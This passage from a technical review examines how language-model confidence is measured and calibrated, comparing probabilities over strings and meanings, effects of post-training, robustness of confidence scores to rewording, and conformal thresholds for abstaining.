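Whether training finds these improvements is a separate matter. A model writes one token at a time, so it has to start adjusting at the first token. To lower the total for Mary Shelley, it must make "Mary" less likely, and also "It", because in this example "It" always leads to her name. The new probability of each token is

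$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{token}) \propto P(\text{token}) \times (1 - 0.357\,g)$$

where $g$ is the chance that the answer will name Mary Shelley if it continues with that token. For "It", $g$ is 1 and the factor is 0.643. If half the sentences beginning with "It" named Percy instead, the factor would be 0.82. The model also needs its overall confidence of 0.70, which determines the size of the correction. It must therefore predict where its answer will end up before writing it.

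This leads to the paper's main conjecture, that a base model will be calibrated over meanings if it can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. It doesn't have to be able to identify the correct answer. Some steps in the argument are better supported than others.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| A model that can predict its own answers needs only a small added circuit to make the adjustment | Proved, if it can make these predictions at every point in the answer |
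| An adjustment that needs only a small circuit is easy to learn | Not proved |
| Pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement unused | Assumed, with a proof of a weaker related result |
| A model with no such improvement left is calibrated | Proved |

The conjecture also requires test questions that resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect that models may be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, whose questions target misconceptions. Suppose a model is 90% confident in its answer to each of 1,000 trivia questions and gets 900 right. It is perfectly calibrated on the full set, but on a benchmark made from the 100 questions it missed, it would have 90% confidence and no correct answers.

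### Base models that answer directly

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two mathematics datasets, GSM8K (school word problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition problems), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each prompt contained five worked examples, and each model answered every question 50 times at temperature 1, which samples from the model's unaltered probabilities.

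The prompts asked for a short answer, a full sentence or, in mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning. For short answers and reasoning in mathematics, a program extracted the final result. Otherwise, the language model Qwen3-14B reduced each response to its core answer. For the factual questions, it also judged which of these answers matched.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. Calibration was about as good for full sentences as for short answers, even though the researchers had varied the sentence structure in the worked examples to encourage different phrasings. If calibration depended on particular strings, spreading each answer over more wordings should have made it worse.

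The table gives calibration errors for three sizes of Qwen3 on OpenMathInstruct-2, measured with a smoothed form of expected calibration error. "Tuned" models were trained further after pretraining.

| Model | Base, short | Base, sentence | Base, reasoning | Tuned, short | Tuned, sentence | Tuned, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
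| Qwen3 8B | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

The errors near 0.95 are suspiciously large. An overconfident model can have an error that high only if it gets at most about 5% of the questions right, so these models may have had trouble with the required answer format as well as with calibration.

A model can be well calibrated without answering accurately. Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error among base models that answered directly. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions had found that larger models were better calibrated.

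Using the same samples to choose an answer and to measure its frequency slightly overstates confidence. For example, if two answers each have a probability of 0.50, the more frequent one will make up about 56% of 50 samples on average. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) chooses the answer from a separate block of samples, which removes this bias if confidence is measured on different samples.

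### What later training changes

The link between calibration and loss applies to training that rewards accurate probabilities. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict example responses, still does this. Training a model to produce preferred or highly rewarded answers generally does not, so the theory gives no reason to expect the model to be calibrated afterwards.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models based on Mistral 7B. The base model and a version with supervised fine-tuning were both fairly well calibrated. A third version, also trained with *direct preference optimisation*, which uses pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely, was significantly miscalibrated. This comparison isolates the effect of preference training better than comparing unrelated models, but it covers only one family. In the abstract of the conference version, Nakkiran and colleagues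 attribute the miscalibration to instruction-tuning procedures in general. That claim is too broad, because the model with only supervised fine-tuning was fairly well calibrated.

Across the larger set of tests, tuned models were often miscalibrated, typically because they were overconfident. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) had earlier reported a similar effect using other measures. Its models tuned with human feedback appeared very poorly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. A higher temperature makes the token probabilities more equal. In the Frankenstein example, a temperature of 2 would lower Mary Shelley's total from 0.70 to about 0.61.

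Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, measured confidence in an answer as the average probability of its tokens. They gave a tuned model's answers to the corresponding base model and used the base model's token probabilities instead. On TriviaQA, this reduced the calibration error from 0.17 to 0.03 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.34 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5 7B and from 0.21 to 0.03 for Olmo 2 7B. On SQuAD, Llama's error fell only from 0.53 to 0.30. All the kinds of post-training they examined in Olmo 2 harmed calibration. These results support the broader claim that post-training harms calibration, but they concern average token probability, which is not a probability over meanings.

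Later training can also target calibration over meanings directly. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning on 10,000 questions, sampling eight answers to each. Besides rewarding correctness, the method gave a right answer more credit when the other seven answers agreed with it, and a wrong answer more credit when the others disagreed with it. The table shows the average calibration error on four question-answering datasets.

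| Model family | Before this training | Reward for correctness only | With the agreement reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.108 |
| Qwen | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.111 |
| Mistral | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.130 |

The models were already poorly calibrated by this measure, and rewarding correctness alone changed the averages little, so this experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning breaks good calibration. The agreement reward improved calibration for all three models, but Llama became less accurate. On the dataset used for training, its accuracy was 27.0%, compared with 30.8% when only correctness was rewarded.

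These errors can't be compared with those in the Apple study, because Yu and colleagues define confidence as $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the semantic entropy. In the Frankenstein example, this gives $e^{-0.80}$, or 0.45, although the top meaning has a probability of 0.70. The score never exceeds the probability of the top meaning, and equals it only when all the meanings are equally likely. A model with perfect semantic calibration could therefore look underconfident by this measure.

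### Why step-by-step reasoning is different

A model that works through a mathematics problem often cannot predict its final answer before it starts, so the conjecture gives no reason to expect calibration. In the experiments, reasoning produced large calibration errors in both base and tuned models. The same base models were well calibrated when they had to answer immediately, so mathematics itself did not cause the errors.

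Base models that reasoned were underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common of the 50 final answers was almost always correct, but it often had a modest lead. Suppose 60% of a model's attempts at every problem reach the right answer and the rest are spread over many wrong ones. The most common answer is then always right, but its semantic confidence is only 0.60, which gives a calibration error of 0.40.

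Whether this is a problem depends on which answer the user receives. If the system takes a vote among the 50 attempts, 0.60 understates its reliability. If it shows one attempt chosen at random, that answer has a 60% chance of being right, so 0.60 is the confidence it should report.

### Testing the conjecture with an adapter

Nakkiran and colleagues tested their explanation by checking whether models could learn to predict their own answers. They used five sizes of the Qwen2.5 base model, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and all three answer styles on GSM8K, for 15 cases in total.

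For each question, they sampled 50 responses and kept only the final answers. They then trained an *adapter*, a small set of weights added to the model, to produce those answers from the question alone. When the responses included reasoning, the adapter had to reproduce the distribution of final answers without it. The training needed no answer key because the adapter learned to copy the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones.

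They measured the adapter's failure on 2,000 new questions as

$$\text{gap} = \text{adapter's average loss} - \text{average semantic entropy of the original model}$$

The gap is zero if the adapter reproduces the model's distribution exactly. Cases with a small gap also had a small calibration error, as the conjecture predicts. Both were large only in the cases with reasoning and when the smallest model answered in sentences.

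The reasoning cases alone would be weak support, because reasoning might make answers hard to predict and separately harm calibration. The smallest model's sentences are more informative because that model answered directly, which usually gives good calibration, yet its adapter and calibration were both poor. This is still only one such case, in a test with one model family and one dataset.

### How the unit decides the verdict

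String probability makes a model that is calibrated over meanings look underconfident, but averaging token probabilities can make it look overconfident. The next table gives scores for two wordings of the same answer in the Frankenstein example, again assuming that the top meaning is right 70% of the time across many such questions.

| Unit of confidence | "Mary Shelley" | "It was written by Mary Shelley" |
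|---|---|---|
| String probability | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Average token probability | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Meaning probability | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Average token probability makes the model look slightly underconfident when it gives the short answer and overconfident when it answers in a full sentence, because every token after "It" in the sentence is certain and raises the average.

A report that a model is overconfident or underconfident is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the probabilities are over strings or meanings. The Apple experiments measured only probabilities over meanings, so they don't show how large the calibration error over strings would be for real models.

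### SimpleQA's repeated-sampling test

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark, which has 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single correct answer. The paper also tested calibration, in a way that mixes two units. The researchers asked four OpenAI models every question 100 times at temperature 1 and compared the frequency of the most common answer with its accuracy. Accuracy rose with frequency for all four models, and the two were roughly equal for o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

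OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) also explains that the test groups answers by string matching. Suppose the correct date is October 23, 2018, and a model writes "October 23, 2018" 40 times, "23 October 2018" 30 times and a wrong date 30 times. The test records a frequency of 40% for the most common answer, although 70% of the answers give the right date. The grader would accept either form because it grades by meaning. The test therefore compares how often the model writes one string with whether that string's meaning is correct, which tends to make the model look less confident than it is.

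The effect may be small, because the prompt asks for the answer in a short labelled field, which probably reduces the variety of wordings. But about a third of the reference answers are dates and a quarter are people's names, and both can often be written in more than one common form. Grouping answers by meaning could raise the top answer's frequency but not lower it, so o1-preview might be somewhat overconfident despite its good result.

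The way the questions were chosen could instead lower accuracy. The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong, which tends to make those models and similar ones look overconfident. This is less of a concern for the base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested on SimpleQA, since those models came from other companies.

The o1-preview result doesn't contradict their theory, which gives no reason to expect calibration after reasoning or reward-based training but doesn't rule it out. They also didn't test step-by-step reasoning on factual questions.

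### Calibration against known probabilities

Most of these tests can check a confidence of 0.70 only against how often similar answers are correct. Simulations can provide an exact probability for each case. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) tests two small OpenAI models on 520 simulated scenarios in which the evidence determines the exact probabilities of three possible states. The models read the evidence and assigned probabilities to three fixed response codes, one for each state.

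The entropy of these raw probabilities had almost no correlation (about −0.001) with the entropy of the exact ones. Dixon then used 240 of the scenarios to fit a correction that converted the models' probabilities into estimates of the exact ones. After this correction, the correlation was 0.742.

Dixon credits both grouping by meaning and calibration for the improvement. But each state in this test had only one code, so there were no paraphrases to combine, and the gain must have come from the fitted correction. The experiment shows that probabilities over distinct meanings can still be a poor measure of uncertainty, but it is not evidence about surface-form competition.

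The fitted relationship suggests one reason. On average, the models' log-odds changed by at least 1.8 units for each one-unit change in the exact log-odds. This would turn an exact probability of 88% against a single alternative into about 98%. The models' probabilities also varied widely around the fitted relationship, which would further weaken the link between the two entropies.

Stating the odds in the prompt doesn't guarantee calibrated probabilities. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick et al., 2025) tested models on simple cases such as coin flips and dice rolls, where the text implied how likely each outcome was. The models' probabilities were poorly calibrated and depended on which words named the outcomes, how common those words were and the order in which they appeared. GPT-4o mini often favoured the first option in the prompt,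 whatever its stated chance, and Llama 3.1 8B favoured the second. In such cases, adding up the probabilities of paraphrases wouldn't fix the main error, because the model has divided its probability wrongly between outcomes with different meanings.

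## Whether confidence scores change when an answer is reworded

Calibration is an average over many questions, so it can hide errors caused by wording. A confidence of 0.7 would look perfectly calibrated if the system were right on 90% of its short answers and 50% of its long ones, and gave both equally often. A January 2026 study therefore tested confidence scores more directly, by changing the wording of a prompt or an answer and measuring how far the score moved. The revised version covers ten kinds of score and 11 models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, on four sets of short factual questions.

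### Three measures of change

To test *robustness* to the prompt, the researchers kept each question fixed and varied the instruction around it, using ten versions such as "Answer the question with minimal words". They compared only prompts that led to the same answer, which excluded about 36% of the prompts on PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects.

The other two measures concern the answer. The model answered each question ten times, and GPT-4o grouped the answers by meaning. Two people who checked the groupings each approved more than 96%. *Stability* measures how little the score varies within the largest group, and *sensitivity* measures how much it differs between the largest group and the smallest. With $c$ for the confidence score and SD for standard deviation:

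$$\text{robustness} = 1 - \text{SD}(c \text{ across prompts})$$
$$\text{stability} = 1 - \text{SD}(c \text{ within the largest group})$$
$$\text{sensitivity} = \left|\text{mean } c \text{ in the largest group} - \text{mean } c \text{ in the smallest}\right|$$

Higher is better for all three measures, but the scales are misleading. Robustness and stability never fall below 0.5, because numbers between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5. On one question about titanium, a Mistral model reported complete confidence under five prompts and none under the other five, yet its robustness was 0.5. In an early version of the study, random scores averaged 0.73 for robustness and 0.75 for stability.

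### Which scores use string probability

Three of the ten scores come from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. *Sequence likelihood* is the probability of the whole answer, normalised for length. *Platt scaling* passes sequence likelihood through an S-shaped curve with two parameters, which the researchers fitted on questions with known answers. *Boosted probability*, from *Are Generative Models Underconfident?* (Dinh and Niehues, 2025), adds the probabilities of the leading tokens at each step.

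*P(True)*, introduced in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), is the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is true. It avoids splitting probability across paraphrases because the model chooses between "True" and "False" however the answer is worded, so "Mary Shelley" and "It was written by Mary Shelley" could both score 0.9. In the paper's tests, P(True) was poorly calibrated without worked examples, with typical values near 50%, but reasonably calibrated with 20 examples. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers also helped on short-answer tasks.

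*Verbalised confidence* avoids string probability in another way, since the model simply writes down how confident it is.

The remaining five are trained predictors, which learn from examples of right and wrong answers. SAPLMA is a small neural network that reads the model's activations at the last token of the answer. *P(IK)*, where IK stands for "I know", reads them at the last token of the question, before the model answers. The attention and hidden scores each reduce part of the model's internal activity to one number. Calib1 is a separate small language model that reads the question and answer as text.

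The table gives the results for instruction-tuned models on PopQA.

| Score | Uses token probabilities of the answer | Calibration error | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | Yes | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| Platt scaling | Yes | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Boosted probability | Yes | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
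| P(True) | No | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| Verbalised confidence | No | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| SAPLMA | No | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| P(IK) | No | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Attention score | No | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Hidden score | No | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Calib1 | No | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

Verbalised confidence is unaffected by how probability divides among wordings, but it separated right answers from wrong ones much less well than sequence likelihood did, and it barely changed when the answer's meaning changed. The study's main contribution is to show that a replacement for string probability must also distinguish between different answers.

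### Why a split answer can look stable

Sequence likelihood's stability of 0.99 is compatible with the idea that wording distorts string probability, because stability measures how much the scores of different wordings vary, and the split can lower all of them together. If a model divides a meaning probability of 0.70 evenly among seven wordings, each has a string probability of 0.10. The standard deviation is zero, so stability is perfect, even though every score is a seventh of what it should be.

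The next table applies the measures to the Frankenstein example, assuming the model produces each answer in proportion to its probability. Answers in the largest group name Mary Shelley, and those in the smallest name Lord Byron.

| Score | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning probability | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| String probability | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| Sequence likelihood (length-normalised) | 0.88 | 0.33 |
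| The same score for every answer | 1.00 | 0.00 |

String probability gets 0.91 even though none of its scores for Mary Shelley is more than half the meaning probability.

The study's rewordings were also mild. The prompts asked for very short answers, so many differences were as small as "Concave" versus "Concave lens". The answers were sampled from the model itself, so they were mostly wordings to which it assigned high probability. A benchmark's reference answer can be a much rarer wording, such as "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley".

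Counting identical answers separately could raise stability further. Suppose nine of ten samples are "Mary Shelley" and the tenth is a different wording that scores 0.30 lower. Stability is 0.91 if all ten samples count, but 0.85 if each distinct wording counts once. The study's tables suggest that it handled this or a similar choice inconsistently. On TriviaQA, sequence likelihood has an average stability of 0.99 for instruction-tuned models and 0.96 for reasoning models, but 0.92 for all models together. If all three averages were calculated the same way, the overall one couldn't be lower than both of the others. The 0.99 on PopQA may therefore be too high.

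### When a score barely moves

A score that never changes has perfect stability and no sensitivity. More generally, squeezing all the scores into a narrower range raises stability and lowers sensitivity. Consistent with this, stability and sensitivity had a rank correlation of about −0.80 across the study's results.

A confidence method can have low sensitivity without losing information. On PopQA, Platt scaling had a sensitivity of only 0.04, compared with 0.21 for sequence likelihood, but both had an AUROC of 0.83 because Platt scaling normally keeps the scores in the same order. In the early version of the study, Platt scaling had a lower sensitivity than random scores (0.05 against 0.09) but a higher AUROC (0.77 against 0.49).

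Dividing sensitivity by the typical variation within a group (one minus stability) gives a fairer comparison. For GPT-4o's average results, this ratio is 2.6 for both sequence likelihood and Platt scaling, about 7 for verbalised confidence and about 19 for P(True). The ratios are rough because they come from rounded averages, but they suggest that P(True) is much better at distinguishing a change of meaning from a change of wording.

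The information that boosted probability loses matters more here. Dinh and Niehues designed it mainly for tasks such as translation, where several next words can be acceptable. In one of their examples, a translation model divides its probability among a comma, "like" and "such as". If the chosen token is one of those with distinctly higher probability than the rest, their method gives it the combined probability of that group. Across their tests, this raised the score's average correlation with output quality from 0.09 to 0.29.

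But in the Frankenstein example, the method adds up the probabilities of rival authors as well as those of different wordings. The leading first tokens are "Mary", "It", "Percy" and "Lord". With the settings Dinh and Niehues used for question answering, all four fall into one cluster with a total probability of 1.00, so "Mary Shelley", "Percy Shelley" and "Lord Byron" all score 1.00. The method can still give lower scores on questions where no token stands out, which may explain its good AUROC on PopQA.

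Sensitivity also ignores the direction of the change. In one of the study's examples, Llama 3.3 70B had to name the type of lens that is thicker at the edges than in the middle. It reported a confidence of 1.00 in the wrong answer, "Convex", and 0.00 in both wordings of the correct answer, "Concave", so its stability and sensitivity scores were both perfect.

The researchers partly addressed this by separating pairs of groups that were both right or both wrong from pairs in which only one was right. P(True)'s average sensitivity rose from 0.23 for the first kind of pair to 0.35 for the second. SAPLMA's rose from 0.17 to 0.27, but sequence likelihood's rose only from 0.18 to 0.20. So P(True) and SAPLMA respond more strongly when a change of meaning also changes whether the answer is correct.

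### Confidence stated in words

Verbalised confidence often barely changes when an answer is reworded, because the model gives nearly every answer a high number. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small instruction-tuned models with three to nine billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy.

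A model's stated confidence may also have little to do with the particular answer it gives. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) describes a model giving one answer with 100% confidence and then, in a second sample, a different answer with 95%. These cannot both be probabilities from the same set of beliefs. In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) identify this failure to take the answer into account as a main cause of overconfidence. They found that fine-tuning a model to base its confidence on its answer substantially improved calibration.

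The robustness of verbalised confidence also depends on which prompt is reworded. In the January study, robustness averaged 0.986 when the researchers reworded the request for an answer, but 0.913 when they reworded the request for a confidence score, for example by asking for a percentage or a phrase such as "Highly Likely" instead of a number from 0 to 1. The main results come from rewording the request for an answer, which rarely affects the request for a confidence score.

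In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) kept the answers fixed and reworded only the request for confidence. Scores moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and 4% to 9% of them crossed a threshold of 0.8. But verbalised confidence still had an AUROC of 0.956 for one model and 0.937 for the other on TriviaQA, far above the average of 0.60 in the January study. Newer or stronger models may be much better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, but these AUROCs are very uncertain because Meyer and colleagues used only 100 questions and the two models made just nine and eight errors.

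Training can also target stated confidence directly. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) describes adding a penalty to reinforcement learning based on the squared gap between stated confidence and correctness, and cites recent claims that this works better than separately trained predictors. The poor results for ordinary prompting therefore don't show that verbalised confidence has to be insensitive.

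### Predictors that read the question or the answer

P(IK) has a sensitivity of exactly zero because it is computed from the question alone, so "Mary Shelley" and "Percy Shelley" must get the same score. The 2022 paper's researchers trained the original version by sampling 30 answers to each question and teaching the model to predict the fraction that would be correct. On TriviaQA, the largest model's predictor reached an AUROC of 0.864 for identifying questions the model would usually answer correctly.

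*CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before answering, which estimates how likely the model is to solve the problem, from confidence after answering, which estimates whether the answer it gave is correct. P(IK) is a sensible score for confidence before answering. It does not change at all when the answer is reworded, but that is a flaw only if someone uses it to judge a particular answer.

SAPLMA has a different weakness because it scores an answer using its last token. In the lens example, it gave "Concave" a score of 1.00 and "Concave lens" only 0.07. Tests with mild rewordings can miss this problem, including the one by Cho and colleagues, in which every rewording kept the same last token.

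Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) used fuller paraphrases in *Factual Confidence of LLMs*. They had a language model write an average of eight for each factual statement or question, and tested confidence scores on eight open models. Trained predictors were the most reliable overall, but the models' confidence was often unstable across equivalent wordings. This suggests that the January study found high stability partly because its answers were short and similar.

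Changes in confidence across wordings can be useful. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) tested models on facts that were each written in five equivalent ways, with a fixed list of possible answers. For each fact, they averaged the model's confidence in its chosen answer across the wordings, counting zero for any wording that led to a different choice. If the model chose the same answer for three of the five wordings, with a confidence of 0.80 each time, its combined confidence would be 0.48.

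This average had the lowest calibration error for 15 of the 17 models that predict text from left to right. For OPT 6.7B, the error fell from 0.154 with one wording to 0.024. Part of the gain probably comes from lowering the scores of overconfident models. Subtracting the second-best answer's probability from the best answer's also lowers scores, and it reduced the same model's error to 0.069 using only one wording. The further drop to 0.024 suggests that disagreement between wordings helps predict whether the model's answer is correct.

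## Deciding when to abstain

A system that can abstain declines to answer when its confidence score falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold usually lowers the error rate among the answers given, but it also lowers *coverage*, the share of questions answered. Farquhar and colleagues compared confidence scores by averaging accuracy over every possible threshold, but an operator has to choose a single threshold.

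Suppose a model answers two questions, and each answer has a meaning probability of 0.70. One answer is a date, and its usual wording has a string probability of 0.65. The other is a description with many possible wordings, and the most probable wording has a string probability of 0.20. A system that abstains when string probability is below 0.5 would give the date but withhold the description, although the model is equally confident in both.

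### Moving the threshold

An operator who notices too many refusals can reset the threshold using *held-out* questions, which have known answers and were not used to build the system. This corrects for the split if it is uniform. For example, if every wording share were one half, halving the threshold would correct for it.

But here the date has a wording share of 0.93, while the description's is only 0.29. A threshold of 0.20 is low enough to accept the description, but it would also accept a date with a meaning probability of only 0.22.

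The next table extends the example to 1,000 questions, with 250 in each row. The model is well calibrated over meanings, and each of the two kinds of answer splits its probability across wordings in the same proportions as before.

| Questions | Meaning probability | String probability | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates the model knows well | 0.90 | 0.84 | 225 |
| Dates it knows poorly | 0.40 | 0.37 | 100 |
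| Descriptions it knows well | 0.90 | 0.26 | 225 |
| Descriptions it knows poorly | 0.40 | 0.11 | 100 |

Different thresholds then give these results.

| Rule | Answered | Wrong | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning probability of at least 0.5 | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| String probability of at least 0.5 | 250 | 25 | 10% |
| String probability of at least 0.3 | 500 | 175 | 35% |
| String probability of at least 0.2 | 750 | 200 | 27% |

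No threshold on string probability can match the first row. The system can keep its error rate at 10% only by declining every description, including those it would usually get right. Separate thresholds for dates and descriptions would fix this example because the share is constant within each type, but the share would still vary among real descriptions.

For short answers, resetting the threshold may remove most of the problem. In *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared two scores for PaLM, a Google model from 2022. One was the string probability of the answer. The other, *repetition*, was the share of ten sampled answers that were identical, apart from capitals and punctuation, to the answer PaLM gave without randomness. They measured the largest share of questions PaLM could answer while staying at least 80% accurate.

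| Test | Score | Calibration error | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, unambiguous | String probability | 0.141 | 44.2% |
| Natural Questions, unambiguous | Repetition | 0.103 | 45.4% |
| TriviaQA | String probability | 0.205 | 87.6% |
| TriviaQA | Repetition | 0.052 | 88.1% |

On TriviaQA, string probability had four times the calibration error of repetition, but almost the same coverage. We would expect this if splitting probability across paraphrases lowered the scores of most short answers by a similar factor. However, coverage had little room to differ, because PaLM answered 72.5% of the questions correctly and had to abstain on only a few to reach 80% accuracy. Repetition is also an imperfect comparison, since it treats a paraphrase as a different answer.

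### Thresholds with a guarantee

A threshold that keeps errors below 10% on the held-out questions may not do so on new ones. *Conformal calibration* adds a small safety margin that makes the limit hold on average. If there are $n$ held-out questions and the operator's limit is $\alpha$, the method picks the lowest threshold at which

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers given} + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

With 99 held-out questions and a limit of 10%, the system may give at most nine wrong answers, because the added one already counts the next question as an error. If that question comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the 100. At most ten of the 100 can be wrong answers, so the chance that the new one is among them is no more than 10%. The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of held-out questions, so an unlucky set can still produce a threshold that is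 too low.

The guarantee holds however good or bad the confidence score is. Suppose a model would get 40% of all questions wrong, and the system may answer at most 10% of all questions wrongly. With a perfect score, the system needs to decline only 30% of the questions, all of which it would have gotten wrong. With a random score, it has to decline 75%. It then answers the other 25% and gets 40% of those wrong, which is 10% of all questions.

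The guarantee therefore allows a high error rate among the answers a user sees. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition of risk because the number of wrong answers never increases as the threshold rises. The error rate among the answers given can rise or fall, so the simple method doesn't apply to it.

In the example with 1,000 questions, a limit of 5% allows about 50 wrong answers. To stay within it, the system has to decline half of the questions if it uses a threshold on meaning probability, and three quarters if it uses one on string probability. Because the guarantee covers all questions together, the system could meet it and still refuse to give any description.

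### Agreement among sampled answers

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested conformal calibration with scores based on string probability and on agreement. Google's Gemini Pro answered each question once without randomness and ten more times with random sampling. The string-probability score was the log-probability of the first answer. For the agreement score, they asked the model how many of the ten sampled answers meant the same as the first, then used its probabilities for the possible replies to compute an expected number of matches, which can take any value from 0 to 10.

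The experiments used 4,000 questions from Temporal Sequences, a reasoning test, and 1,000 from TriviaQA. On Temporal Sequences, Gemini Pro often wrote long answers. Asked when someone could have gone to the library, it gave the right times and then went through the person's whole day. The table shows results on test questions with the largest held-out sets.

| Test | Limit | Score | Declined | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
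|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences | 10% | Agreement | 11.7% | 8.2% |
| Temporal Sequences | 10% | Log-probability | 21.9% | 8.4% |
| Temporal Sequences | 5% | Agreement | 33.1% | 3.5% |
| Temporal Sequences | 5% | Log-probability | 61.4% | 3.8% |
| TriviaQA | 10% | Agreement | 65.3% | 7.1% |
| TriviaQA | 10% | Log-probability | 54.4% | 6.2% |

Both scores stayed within the limit in every row, but on Temporal Sequences log-probability led to almost twice as many refusals as agreement. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, log-probability did better than agreement at this limit and somewhat worse at a limit of 20%.

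The pattern fits the wording account, because long answers can be worded in more ways than short ones. Length alone also lowers a string's probability, but Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues report that normalising for length never improved the log-probability score. The experiment still doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because the agreement score used ten extra answers, which can reveal faulty reasoning that doesn't show in the probability of a single answer.

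The TriviaQA rows also show how much the definition of risk matters. Under the agreement score, the system answered only 34.7% of the questions and gave wrong answers to 7.1% of all questions, so roughly one in five of its answers was wrong, despite the 10% limit. Under log-probability, about one in seven of its answers was wrong.

With a simpler agreement score, which compared answers in pairs and counted whole matches, the model abstained on every TriviaQA question at the 10% limit when the held-out set was large. Even answers that matched all ten samples must have been wrong too often. Gemini Pro was either repeating the same errors, which no measure of agreement can detect, or counting different answers as matches.

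Grading also depends on wording, and a conformal guarantee covers only the errors that the grading method detects. In a check of 100 Temporal Sequences answers, a common measure of word overlap produced 45 grading mistakes, while asking Gemini Pro to compare each answer with the reference produced four. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used Gemini Pro for grading and calculated that the true error rate might be up to five percentage points higher than the measured one.

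### Adaptive conformal semantic entropy

A newer method starts from semantic entropy and raises the uncertainty score when the groups of answers look unreliable. Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026), in *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*, sample ten answers and group them by their embeddings. Each answer belongs partly to every group, according to its similarity to the group's centre. The entropy over groups, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, is the basic score $u$. The adjusted score is

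$$\hat u = \frac{\lambda u}{1 + (\lambda - 1)u}$$

The factor $\lambda$ lies between 1 and 2. It rises when, for example, the largest group has few members or its members are not very similar.

In their illustration, a model asked ten times for the capital of Australia answers "Sydney" nine times and "Canberra" once. The basic score is 0.55, just below the cut-off of 0.58, so the system would answer "Sydney". The adjustment raises the score to 0.62, so the system declines to answer. If all ten answers had been "Sydney", $u$ would be zero, and no value of $\lambda$ could raise the score.

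The illustration also doesn't follow from the published formulas. It gives the two cities weights of 0.87 and 0.13, but even if their embeddings were completely unrelated, with a cosine similarity of zero, the formulas would give about 0.63 and 0.37, and a basic score of 0.95. More similar embeddings would push the score closer to 1. As written, the formulas give a score of zero for a single group and close to 1 for almost any split into two, so placing one paraphrase in the wrong group could change the result from complete confidence to almost complete uncertainty.

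On TriviaQA with a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, the reported AUROC was 0.88 for the adjusted score, 0.73 for semantic entropy as Kuhn and colleagues defined it, and 0.65 for token entropy. Without the adjustment, the score reached 0.77, so most of the gain over ordinary semantic entropy came from the adjustment rather than the new grouping.

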